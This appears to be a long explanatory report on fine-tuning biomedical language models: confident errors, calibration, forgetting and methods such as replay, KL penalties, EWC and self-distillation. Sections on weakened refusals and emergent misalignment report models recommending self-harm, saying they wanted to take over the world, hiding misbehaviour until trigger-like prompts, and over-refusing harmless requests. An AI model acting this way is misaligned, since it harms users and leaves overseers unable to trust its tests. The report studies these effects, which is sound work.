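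This looks much more like a learned habit of answering. Shen and colleagues also found that the model's internal signals for known and unknown subjects were clearly separate before fine-tuning but overlapped afterwards. An earlier study, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fits this at least in timing, as it reports that confident errors appear at the same time as the new knowledge.

All these experiments trained the model on short questions and answers until it had memorised them. The raw papers used in CPT contain far fewer questions with confident short answers, so CPT alone may do less to discourage a model from answering "I don't know". The risk is greater in the SFT stage if developers use it to teach new facts.

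### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right 80 per cent of the time. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If a model answers 100 questions with 90 per cent confidence and gets 60 right, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points.

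*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models predict text with well-calibrated probabilities after pretraining and become worse calibrated after SFT and reinforcement learning (RL). The effect of further fine-tuning is less consistent. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested twelve ways of computing a confidence score on six models and three tasks (translation, question answering and maths), for 216 combinations, and measured how well the scores ranked good answers above bad ones. SFT made the ranking worse in 112 combinations and better in 104, and the significant changes were split about evenly between improvements and declines. Nothing about the original model predicted whether the ranking would improve or decline.

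The medical evidence is thinner. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a medical model that answers questions about images had an average calibration error of 44 points, compared with 28 for a general one. The two were built from different base models, so the gap can't be attributed to medical training. *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) found Meditron 7B overconfident when its confidence was between 40 and 80 per cent, yet rated medical models as better calibrated than some general ones. A hospital that uses confidence scores to decide which answers a doctor should check would have to retest the scores after every round of fine-tuning.

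### Weakened refusals

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken these refusals. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found the same with 7B versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Both models complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on school maths, film-review sentiment or code, and adding harmful examples to the training data made this worse. The paper treats the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which refusals weaken because the new data never calls for them.

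Medical data can have the same effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on MedQA exam questions substantially weakened its refusals on three sets of harmful requests. The exam questions contain nothing harmful, so a hospital or university group could weaken a model's refusals without noticing.

Finished medical models are not consistently safer or less safe than general ones. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, wrote 270 harmful orders for a simulated hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or pushing a patient out of bed, and used them to compare fourteen medical models with their general counterparts. Seven of the medical models broke medical ethics less often. On average the medical models did 3.4 points better, a difference well within chance (p = 0.45).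 The UltraMedical models were safer than their originals. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe, and MedGemma was less safe at 4B and safer at 27B.

This comparison could hardly have found a large loss. Many of the medical models come from Llama, and Llama-family models broke the rules in 81 per cent of cases on average, so fine-tuning could remove few refusals. Finished models have also usually had more than one kind of training, and some developers may have added safety examples. The MedQA experiment is therefore better evidence of the effect of medical fine-tuning alone.

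Weak refusals matter more if the model can also do more harm, but OpenAI's misuse tests showed no consistent increase in hazardous biological ability from GPT-5.5 to the specialised GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

### Deliberately bad medical advice

As well as weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025, and Turner and colleagues reproduced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. *Activation Oracles* (2025) notes that, when asked questions unrelated to the training data, models trained on such advice have recommended self-harm or said that they wanted to take over the world.

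Broad misalignment after fine-tuning comes from bad advice in the training data, not from the subject. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after SFT on incorrect advice in several fields but stayed normal after SFT on correct advice in the same fields. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites evidence that models also stay normal after training on harmless versions of other datasets. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and scores refusals separately from other misbehaviour.

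Training on ordinary biomedical literature is therefore a different case, though the data still contains mistakes. A clinician who checked 60 items from an early version of Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' medical training set rejected ten, some only because the answer was cut short. The OpenAI study found that the effect depends on how much of the data is wrong. Training on natural human-written text caused broad misbehaviour only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

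Researchers disagree about how easily the effect appears, even with bad data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes it as robust across model families and sizes. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and that models usually learn the task before they start to misbehave. Stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. In *Activation Oracles*, half of each training set was ordinary conversation, and only one of six small models misbehaved noticeably. It was not one of the two trained on bad medical advice.

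### What later training repairs

A short round of harmless training can remove the visible signs of emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study, 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in a model that had trained on insecure code. But *Knowingly Wrong* describes a later experiment, from 2026, in which misbehaviour disappeared from general tests after harmless fine-tuning and returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. A developer who tests the model only with general questions would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

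Willingness to admit ignorance is harder to restore without side effects. Shen and colleagues found that light re-alignment brought the share of replies admitting ignorance to at most 19 per cent. Mixing other data into the fact training (replay) kept the share between 49 and 81 per cent, and their own method, which limits how far the model can change, kept it at 95 per cent or more. Training a model directly to decline can make it decline too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested two models that had learned to abstain when the documents in the prompt did not contain the answer. They correctly declined about 90 per cent of unanswerable questions, up from 36 and 57 per cent, but attempted fewer than half of the answerable ones, and their accuracy on those fell by more than half. The benchmark also accepts answers from the model's own knowledge, which these models had learned not to use, and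 this explains part of the fall.

Training aimed at calibration improves it. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence on general-knowledge, maths and trivia questions. Its calibration also improved on medical and legal questions, which were not in the training data, and its accuracy hardly changed. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between confidence and correctness rose from 0.04 to 0.73 after training. Part of that rise comes from a change in how confidence was measured, since the untrained models stated it in words and the trained models had it read from their internal signals. Neither result shows that general instruction or safety training would improve calibration.

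The evidence on instruction-following is indirect. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did not follow their medical SFT with general instruction training, so their IFEval scores reflect the loss before any attempt to repair it. MedGemma and ClinFusion lost less, which suggests that developers can avoid much of the loss, but it is unclear which step made the difference.

*RefusalGuard* and *Unforgotten Safety* both tested ways to protect refusals during fine-tuning, rather than a later round of safety training. A safety instruction in the prompt is a poor substitute. When Nakao and Takemoto told the seventeen least safe models in their test to behave responsibly, the rate of violations fell only from 90 to 85 per cent. With the instruction, MedGemma 4B refused 96 per cent of harmless orders, up from 7.

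## Why does new training overwrite old abilities?

A language model uses the same weights to predict text about enzymes, arithmetic and history. Further training adjusts those weights to reduce the loss on the new text alone, so old abilities can decay even if nothing in that text contradicts them.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model with two inputs predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights are 1. It fits an old case exactly, predicting the right answer of 2 for the inputs (1, 1). In a new case, the inputs are (1, 0) and the right answer is 3, but the model predicts 1.

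Take the loss as half the squared error. The slope for each weight is then the error (prediction minus right answer, here −2) times that weight's input, which gives −2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. One step with a learning rate of 0.5 gives

w₁ = 1 − 0.5 × (−2) = 2

w₂ = 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1

The prediction for the new case has improved from 1 to 2, but the model now predicts 3 for the old case, where the correct answer is still 2. More training steps on the new case push w₁ towards 3 and the model's prediction for the old case towards 4.

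This damage was avoidable, since the weights (3, −1) fit both cases. Training on the new case alone never reaches them because the second input is zero in that case, so the loss has no slope with respect to w₂ and w₂ stays at 1.

*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) derives a more general version of this result for features, the properties of an input that a network has learned to represent. If the old and new tasks use entirely different features, the new training does not push the old ones to change. Forgetting is worst when the tasks share features but need them to move the prediction in opposite directions. Biomedical papers share grammar, vocabulary and much general knowledge with other text, so some overlap in features is unavoidable.

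### When there is no room for both

Sometimes no setting of a model's weights fits both the old and the new training data. Suppose a model has one weight and computes prediction = w × x. An old case with x = 1 and the answer 2 needs w = 2, while a new case with x = 2 and the answer 2 needs w = 1. The best compromise by squared error, w = 1.2, predicts 1.2 for the old case and 2.4 for the new one. With a second weight b, so that prediction = w × x + b, the model can fit both cases using w = 0 and b = 2. The one-weight model had too little capacity, which is the amount of information a model's weights can hold.

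Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested whether real forgetting has this cause. They cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. They pretrained one model with only 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per weight, and compared it with a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight. They then trained both further on Spanish text, with a penalty for changes to the models' earlier predictions.

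The lightly pretrained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily pretrained one got worse at English as it improved at Spanish, and changing the strength of the penalty only changed the balance between the two. A small model trained from the start on mixtures of English and Spanish, until it stopped improving, could not reach a low loss on both languages at once, so a better training order would not have helped.

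Further experiments supported this. Models of the same size forgot more if they had been pretrained longer, and larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English, while a strong penalty kept the small and heavily pretrained models from reaching the target within 100 passes through the data.

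The small open models that a hospital might run may have little spare room for biology. Pretraining on 7 to 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of training compute, but developers often train small models on far more, up to 60,000 tokens per weight, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. However, most of Marek and colleagues' own models had at most 46 million weights, and the team inferred capacity from model size and pretraining loss instead of measuring it.

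*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports a similar pattern in larger models. OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, did worse after instruction tuning if its pretraining had passed 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per weight. The seven-billion-weight version showed no decline up to 3 trillion tokens, only about 430 per weight.

### Why large steps do more damage

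The learning rate affects forgetting even when a model has spare capacity. In the two-weight example, the right answer for the new case is 3. A learning rate of 0.5 left the new prediction at 2, and a rate of 1.5 would have moved both w₁ and the new prediction to 4. Both predictions miss by one, so the loss on the new case is the same, but the old prediction is 3 at the lower rate and 5 at the higher one.

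Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same effect in four language models with about a billion weights each. They fine-tuned each model on conversations at several learning rates and compared the versions at equal training loss. Versions trained at higher rates scored lower on six general tests, and their internal signals had moved further from the original model's, mostly during the first steps. They also found that doubling the learning rate roughly doubles how far these signals move in one step but less than doubles the fall in loss. A model trained with larger steps therefore moves further for the same fall in loss.

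The damage one step can do also depends on how badly the model predicts the new text. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove that

forgetting in one step ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. At small learning rates the first term dominates, so when the loss falls from 4 to 1, the limit roughly halves. Early steps on unfamiliar text can therefore do the most harm, although the formula gives only an upper limit, and the actual forgetting may be much smaller.

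A low learning rate also has drawbacks. Marek and colleagues found that halving an already low rate doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same loss and brings less and less benefit. Prashant and colleagues taught Qwen3 4B facts about invented authors. Ordinary SFT raised accuracy on these facts from 53.5 to 83.5 per cent but lowered scores on four general tests by 9.6 points on average. A small fixed rate reduced that drop to 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8 per cent. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the lowest rate was also the best for the new task, perhaps because labelling the stance of a text requires few new facts.

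Some of the forgetting in heavily pretrained models may come from sharpness, which is how much small changes to a model's weights alter its predictions, rather than from a lack of room. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues found that this makes a model sharper. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the point in pretraining where the developers had begun to lower the rate.

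Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this is correlational. Marek and colleagues also found that models pretrained at a higher learning rate to the same loss forgot less later. But sharpness doesn't easily explain why their small model could not learn English and Spanish well even when it trained on both from the start. Both causes are probably real.

### Penalising changed predictions

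If forgetting happens because the loss ignores old predictions, one remedy is to put them back into it. Marek and colleagues use

total loss = loss on new text + λ × D

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on old text have moved from the original model's:

D = Σ p(v) log (p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the original model and the model in training give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The penalty averages D over the positions in the old text. Suppose that after "insulin lowers blood" the original model gives 0.6 to "glucose", 0.3 to "sugar" and 0.1 to everything else. If training swaps the first two probabilities, D is 0.6 log 2 + 0.3 log 0.5, or about 0.21. If the probabilities stay the same, D is zero and the penalty has no effect on training.

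Ordinary replay instead mixes old text into training and uses the usual next-token loss on it. This works if the text comes from the model's own training data, but text from elsewhere can increase forgetting. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned an instruction-following Llama model with one billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Without access to Llama's original data, they replayed text from the pretraining data of another open model, OLMo 3. Ordinary replay caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model was learning a second unfamiliar kind of text. The KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated forgetting, because it only penalizes changes in the model's predictions.

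### Replaying text the model writes itself

Most developers do not release their pretraining data, but a language model can generate a replacement. Pretraining fits the model's probabilities to its training text, so text sampled from the model resembles that text. Marek and colleagues had the Llama model generate text from only the marker that opens a document. Its first three samples were the beginnings of a clinical trial report, a passage about Cinderella and a piece of Python code.

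Self-generated text also makes ordinary replay safe on average. When the samples come from the original model, the average next-token loss on them equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so it is lowest when the model's predictions match the original's. Individual samples still push the model in random directions, which may be why the KL penalty did better in the Verilog experiment.

In a small demonstration, the team taught a model with 2 million weights four tasks on digits in sequence: addition, reversal, sorting and addition modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, the model lost each earlier skill as it learned the next, but replaying self-generated examples preserved them all. The team also pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of web text and then trained it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Penalties on real text and on self-generated text each greatly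 reduced forgetting. In a separate experiment, replay also allowed a high learning rate without the usual extra forgetting, which shortened training.

Text that a model generates without a prompt covers what it learned in pretraining better than how it behaves as an assistant. Shi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models lost 35 points on tests that required written answers, and they traced much of the loss to shorter replies. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the models' median reply to IFEval's instructions fell from 190 words to 20. They then applied the same KL penalty to different texts and measured the average change in IFEval scores across three models and two subjects.

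| Text that the penalty covers | Change in IFEval score (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −44.9 |
| The new training answers | −43.3 |
| Text the model writes from an empty page | −14.2 |
| The model's own answers to general instructions | −2.6 |

The penalty mainly protects performance on the kind of text it covers, so which abilities survive depends largely on the choice of replay text. For example, *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture that includes some of its original training data and new outputs from the unmodified model, to try to preserve chat, instruction-following and reasoning.

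### The stability gap

Replay doesn't prevent a drop in performance on old tasks at the start of new training, which researchers call the stability gap. The two-weight model shows why. Even if the loss includes both cases, the old case has no error at the weights (1, 1), so its slope is zero and it doesn't affect the first step. The weights move to (2, 1) just as before, and the old prediction rises from 2 to 3. The old case now has an error, so it starts to affect the updates. Over the next three steps its prediction goes to 2.5, 2.5 and 2.375, and it returns to 2 as the weights approach (3, −1).

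De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars discovered the gap in image classifiers by testing them after every training step instead of only at the end of each task (*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, 2022). In one sequence of twenty tasks with replay, the networks finished with an average accuracy of 32.9 per cent, but their accuracy on earlier tasks had averaged 0.5 per cent at its lowest points. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) found the gap even when the network trained on all the old data together with the new, so incomplete replay is not the cause.

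Guo, Fu and colleagues found a similar dip in medical CPT (*Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, 2025). They trained OpenLlama-3B on 50 billion tokens of medical web text and tracked its average score on four medical tests. The score fell during the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and passed its starting point. Perplexity on medical encyclopaedia text fell steadily throughout, so during the initial drop the model got better at predicting medical text but worse at answering medical questions. Scores on everyday reasoning also dipped and recovered.

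The team did not replay any old data, but argues that medical web pages contain enough general language to act as a weak form of replay. It then changed the training in three ways. The model read a smaller set of 5 billion tokens four times, instead of 50 billion once. To choose the medical text for this set, the team trained a simple word-sequence model on medical encyclopaedia articles and kept the web pages it predicted best. The set also kept the proportions of OpenLlama's original training mixture, with medical text replacing only the general web pages, which made up 82 per cent of that mixture.

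| Training of OpenLlama-3B | Tokens processed | Medical average (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.2 |
| Medical text, one pass | 50 billion | 37.4 |
| Medical text with the best amount of replay | 50 billion | 39.5 |
| All three changes | 20 billion | 40.7 |

The new method produced a larger gain with 40 per cent of the computation. But OpenLlama started at about 25 per cent on three of the four tests, the score expected from guessing among four options, and almost half of the total gain came from one of these tests, MedMCQA. The three changes also improved the choice of text, so closing the stability gap may not have produced the whole gain.

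Guo and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3 8B to make Llama-3-Physician. Its medical average fell slightly after CPT, which the team attributes to not knowing Llama 3's original data mixture. After further fine-tuning on each test's training questions, it averaged 76.7 per cent, compared with 69.8 for Llama 3 fine-tuned without CPT and 70.8 for a version first trained on 50 billion medical tokens with ordinary CPT. Most of the lead again came from MedMCQA, where Llama-3-Physician scored 81.4, against 60.0 and 61.8 for the other two. On the other three tests, it led the version without CPT by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The gain of about 20 points on MedMCQA could mean that the selected web pages overlapped with the test's questions.

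The cause of the gap in language models remains unsettled. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey published in March, calls it "theoretically underexplained".

### Erased or only harder to reach

A fine-tuned model that gives a wrong answer may still have the knowledge to answer correctly. In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan suggested that fine-tuning can change which task a model infers from a prompt. The fine-tuning data was mostly in English, so they translated prompts into other languages to make them less similar to it. This restored some of the lost abilities without changing the weights.

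Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested the idea by pretraining a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people and teaching it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within 150 steps. To see whether the facts had survived, they briefly retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was close to 100 per cent for copies made during those first 150 steps and 96 per cent for copies made at the end of training. The retraining did not include the facts being tested, so the model must still have held them.

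According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), training on many new facts with similar answers shifts the model's internal signals in one common direction, for old questions as well as new ones. Suppose a model is asked which disease results from a lack of vitamin C, and it gives a raw score of 5 to scurvy, 3 to the next disease and 2 to the highest-scoring gene name. Training on thousands of questions about genes might add 4 to the score of every gene name, whatever the question. The top gene name then wins with 6, but scurvy still scores higher than every other disease, and subtracting 4 from the gene names makes scurvy the top answer again.

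In Palit and colleagues' controlled experiments, the model lost the old facts, partly recovered them as it learned the new ones, and then slowly began to lose them again, all without replay. The network rescales its internal signals to a fixed size, so a large common shift suppresses the details that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, it needs those details, so training shrinks the shift and the old facts partly return. They later erode because the model's answers for them drift towards the answers for new facts with similar subjects, which agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that similar names cause interference.

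The team also tested OLMo 2 1B, a real pretrained model. When trained on facts about invented people, it lost old facts and then recovered some of them. It did not recover them when trained on facts about real products and their makers. In both cases, removing the largest direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. Most of the apparent loss was therefore reversible, at least in this one model.

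A repair method also suggests that much of the old ability survives fine-tuning. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B unchanged and attached a small network that corrects their final signals. The network has about 0.13 per cent as many weights as the original model, and it brought the average general score to 93.4 per cent of the original models' level. The method learns from labelled general examples, so it may have taught the models a little, but a network that small cannot hold much general knowledge.

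### How to tell the two apart

The recovery test that Zheng and colleagues used also suits a biomedical model. A team can collect several hundred facts that the original model answers reliably under different wordings, train the model on its domain corpus and ask again. If some answers are now wrong, the team rewords the questions and adds a few worked examples to the prompt. If the correct answers return, the model still had the facts but failed to retrieve them. If not, the team briefly fine-tunes a copy on half of the facts and tests it on the other half. The facts in one half must not reveal answers in the other, or the test would measure new learning instead of recovery. Running the same procedure on a model that never had the facts shows how many correct answers come from retraining and guessing alone.

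Researchers can also check what a network has kept by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on its internal signals while its weights stay fixed. If the probe can still separate the old categories, the network has kept the information and only its output layer has stopped using it. In image classifiers, *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) found that replaying a small amount of old data protected the internal signals, but keeping the output layer aligned with them took much more. Pretrained networks lost almost none of this internal information.

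These tests can prove that knowledge survived but not that it is gone, because a better prompt or a longer repair might still recover it. Whether it survived also affects the choice of remedy. A short round of retraining can restore access to many facts at once, as it did for the fictional people, but a model can only relearn an erased fact from text that contains it. Zheng and colleagues' new facts were about entirely different people from the old ones. A domain corpus of billions of tokens overlaps far more with what a model already knows, so training on one may erase a larger share of knowledge than their 4 per cent.

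## Which training methods keep old abilities, and at what cost?

When training a model on new data, developers can limit forgetting by adding elements such as old examples, a penalty for changing the model, extra weights or a second copy of the model. Each addition requires more computing time or storage, or makes the model learn less from the new data. Methods differ widely in the size of these drawbacks and in how much forgetting they prevent.

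### Eleven strategies on ten biomedical datasets

Zeng and colleagues released MedCL-Bench in March 2026 to compare such methods under equal conditions. They trained a model on ten biomedical datasets, one after another. The tasks were answering questions, checking health and science claims, finding relations between genes, drugs and diseases, classifying documents, and assigning topics to articles about COVID-19. The model went through at most 1,000 training examples from each dataset ten times before moving on to the next. The team repeated the training with the datasets in eight different orders. The main experiments used T5-base, an older Google model with about 222 million weights.

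In the table below, final accuracy is the average over all ten datasets at the end of the sequence. The last column compares the model's accuracy on each earlier dataset at the end of the sequence with its accuracy just after training on that dataset. All figures are averages over the eight orders.

| Strategy | What it adds to training | Final accuracy (per cent) | Change on earlier datasets (points) |
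|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | Nothing | 28.5 | −46.1 |
| O-LoRA | Small low-rank updates, kept separate from earlier ones | 42.1 | −34.4 |
| EWC | Penalty on changing important weights | 48.1 | −26.3 |
| A-GEM | Stored examples that limit each update (cheaper version of GEM) | 51.8 | −24.3 |
| LAMOL | Old examples that the model generates itself | 52.1 | −21.8 |
| L2 | Equal penalty on changing any weight | 59.1 | −16.6 |
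| Replay | Five stored examples per dataset | 60.3 | −10.7 |
| TCL | Small separate weights for each task | 70.5 | none |
| GEM | Stored examples that limit each update | 70.9 | −4.3 |
| Adapters | Small trainable blocks for each task | 72.5 | none |
| Joint training | All ten datasets at once | 76.1 | not applicable |

Adapters are small blocks of new weights that developers insert into a frozen model, one set per task. Training on the tenth dataset cannot damage performance on the first, because it leaves the first task's weights unchanged. Final accuracy was also nearly the same in every training order, between 72.0 and 73.3 per cent. The drawback is that the system must know which task it faces before it can load the right weights. That is easy for a hospital pipeline that labels drug interactions, but harder for an assistant, which gets questions that belong to no listed task. Separate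 weights also prevent tasks from helping each other, which may explain part of the gap between adapters and joint training.

Replay needed roughly four to nine times the GPU-hours of plain training, depending on the model. GEM, which removes the part of each update that would raise the loss on stored examples, needed more than six times the GPU-hours of plain training on T5-base. Joint training was more accurate and needed less compute, about two to six times the GPU-hours of plain training. But it requires all the data in one place, and privacy rules often stop hospitals from pooling records. A team whose datasets arrive one at a time would also have to repeat joint training for each new dataset.

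The model's scores fell most on assigning topics to COVID-19 articles. An article can have several topics, and an answer counted only if all of them were right. A model that gets each of three topics right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets all three right only 73 per cent of the time. Some of the apparent forgetting therefore probably comes from the scoring. Scores generally fell less on question answering and relation extraction, where the model picks one answer from a short list.

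The ranking changed when the team tested newer models, using a single task order and five passes per dataset. GEM's final accuracy fell from 68.8 per cent on T5-base to 38.2 on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights and 55.6 on one with 4 billion. On the smaller Qwen model, adapters fell from 68.4 to 59.7, while plain sequential training rose from 23.2 to 41.4. The T5 results alone are therefore not enough for a hospital to choose a method for a current model.

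### Penalties on weight change

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to protect old abilities without keeping any old data. It adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on new data + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ is the current value of weight i, wᵢ* is its value after the old training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the old predictions depend on that weight. Developers usually compute it by squaring the slope of the answer's log probability with respect to the weight and averaging over old data. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on weights that mattered more to the old predictions.

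The two-weight model from the previous section shows the weakness of this approach. Its prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. The old case needs w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the new case needs w₁ = 3. Both weights matter equally to the old case, so F is 1 for each. With λ = 1, the total loss is lowest at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, so the model predicts 2 instead of 3 on the new case and 3 instead of 2 on the old one. With λ = 9, w₁ only reaches 1.2. The old prediction is then 2.2, which is nearly right, but the new one is 1.2, still far from 3.

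The weights (3, −1) would fit both cases, but EWC penalises the change in w₂ even though it would cancel the damage from changing w₁. The formula treats each weight separately, so it cannot account for one change offsetting another. A version that tracked every pair of weights could, but T5-base has about 25 quadrillion pairs.

In MedCL-Bench, EWC closed 20 points of the 48-point gap between plain sequential training and joint training. The L2 penalty, which uses the same formula but gives every weight the same importance Fᵢ, closed 31. EWC's importance estimates did not help, and they may have hurt. If a model already answers an old task with high confidence, the slopes of the loss are close to zero, so F is tiny and the penalty hardly restrains the weights. F is also calculated at the old weights, so it becomes less accurate as training moves away from them.

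Zeng and colleagues conclude that penalties bring limited benefit, but this is truer of EWC than of L2. L2 finished only about a point behind replay and needed no stored examples, though its result varied from 51.9 to 69.9 per cent with the order of the tasks. Both penalties did clearly better on the 4-billion-weight Qwen model, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to fit new data without changing its old predictions. EWC, however, has to store an old value and a value of F for every weight.

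### Self-distillation: the model as its own teacher

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of every token in a given answer, including phrasing the model would never have chosen. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, proposed a way to learn from the same answers while changing the model less. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses two copies of one model, a student and a teacher, and repeats four steps:

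1. The student gets a question and writes its own answer.
2. The teacher gets the same question together with a worked answer. It then goes through the student's text and, at each position, computes its probabilities for the next token.
3. A training step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a few per cent of the way towards the student's, so that the teacher improves too.

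If x is the question and c is the worked answer, the loss is

L = KL(student given x ‖ teacher given x and c) = average of log [student(y | x) / teacher(y | x, c)]

where the average runs over answers y that the student writes. In the experiments, the team got better results with the two models exchanged inside the divergence. At each token of the student's answer, this version computes

Σ T(v) log (T(v) / S(v))

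where T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. The first version weights each token by the student's own probability, so a correct word that the student considers nearly impossible has little influence. The second weights it by the teacher's.

Suppose the question is which drug reverses an opioid overdose. At the position of the drug's name, the student gives naloxone a probability of 0.3 and other words 0.7, while the teacher, which has seen the answer, gives 0.9 and 0.1. The loss there is 0.9 log 3 + 0.1 log (1/7), or about 0.79. For most of the surrounding words, the two copies agree and the loss is close to zero, so training leaves those predictions mostly unchanged.

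Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether such a teacher is both accurate and close to the original model. On a task of choosing the right software tool for a request, Qwen2.5 7B solved 42 per cent of the examples by itself and all of them with the worked answer in its prompt. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for the teacher and 1.26 nats for the model after SFT on the same answers. The 0.68 figure doesn't show how far the student had moved by the end of training, and the team measured it only on the tool task.

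The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B in per cent. The medical training set had about 20,000 questions, and the science set consisted of chemistry questions. The general average covers six tests, including IFEval, which measures instruction-following.

| Measure | Original | After SFT | After SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
| General average after medical training | 65.5 | 60.2 | 65.4 |
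| IFEval after medical training | 74.3 | 56.6 | 72.3 |
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| General average after chemistry training | 65.5 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| IFEval after chemistry training | 74.3 | 35.3 | 66.8 |

To test how well each method taught new facts, the team used Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025, about 200,000 tokens. After continued pretraining (CPT) on the articles, the model answered 9 per cent of questions fully correctly, compared with 80 per cent after SFT on question-and-answer pairs and 89 per cent after SDFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, the figures were 7, 80 and 98 per cent. SDFT came close to the original model with the correct article in its prompt, which scored 91 per cent on the first set of questions and 100 per cent on the indirect ones.

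SDFT took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times as long, because the student has to write an answer for every training example. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. On the chemistry questions, the 3B Qwen2.5 model did worse with SDFT than with SFT, while the 7B model did four points better and the 14B model seven. Students also sometimes copied the teacher's wording, opening with phrases such as "Based on the text" when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely fixed this.

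Reasoning models may benefit most from SDFT. Shenfeld and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B Think, which writes long chains of reasoning, on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and shortened its responses by 29 per cent, while SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7 per cent and preserved most of the response length.

### Where self-distillation falls short

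Two later papers qualify these results. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (September 2026), Zuin, Huet and colleagues report more than 1,200 training runs on Qwen2.5 7B and a 3-billion-weight Ministral model. They varied who writes the training text, how fast the teacher follows the student, and the direction of the KL divergence. They also ran SFT on the same answers at seven learning rates, which showed how much new accuracy it could reach for each level of general ability lost.

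Self-distillation (SDFT) usually gave a better trade-off than this curve, in 17 of 20 comparisons on Qwen and 14 of 20 on Ministral. But SFT learned the new task best in most cases, though it lost 3 to 21 points on general tests. The exceptions were Qwen on chemistry and on tool use, two of the tasks in the original paper. The claim that SDFT consistently beats SFT therefore holds for the balance between learning and forgetting, but not for learning alone.

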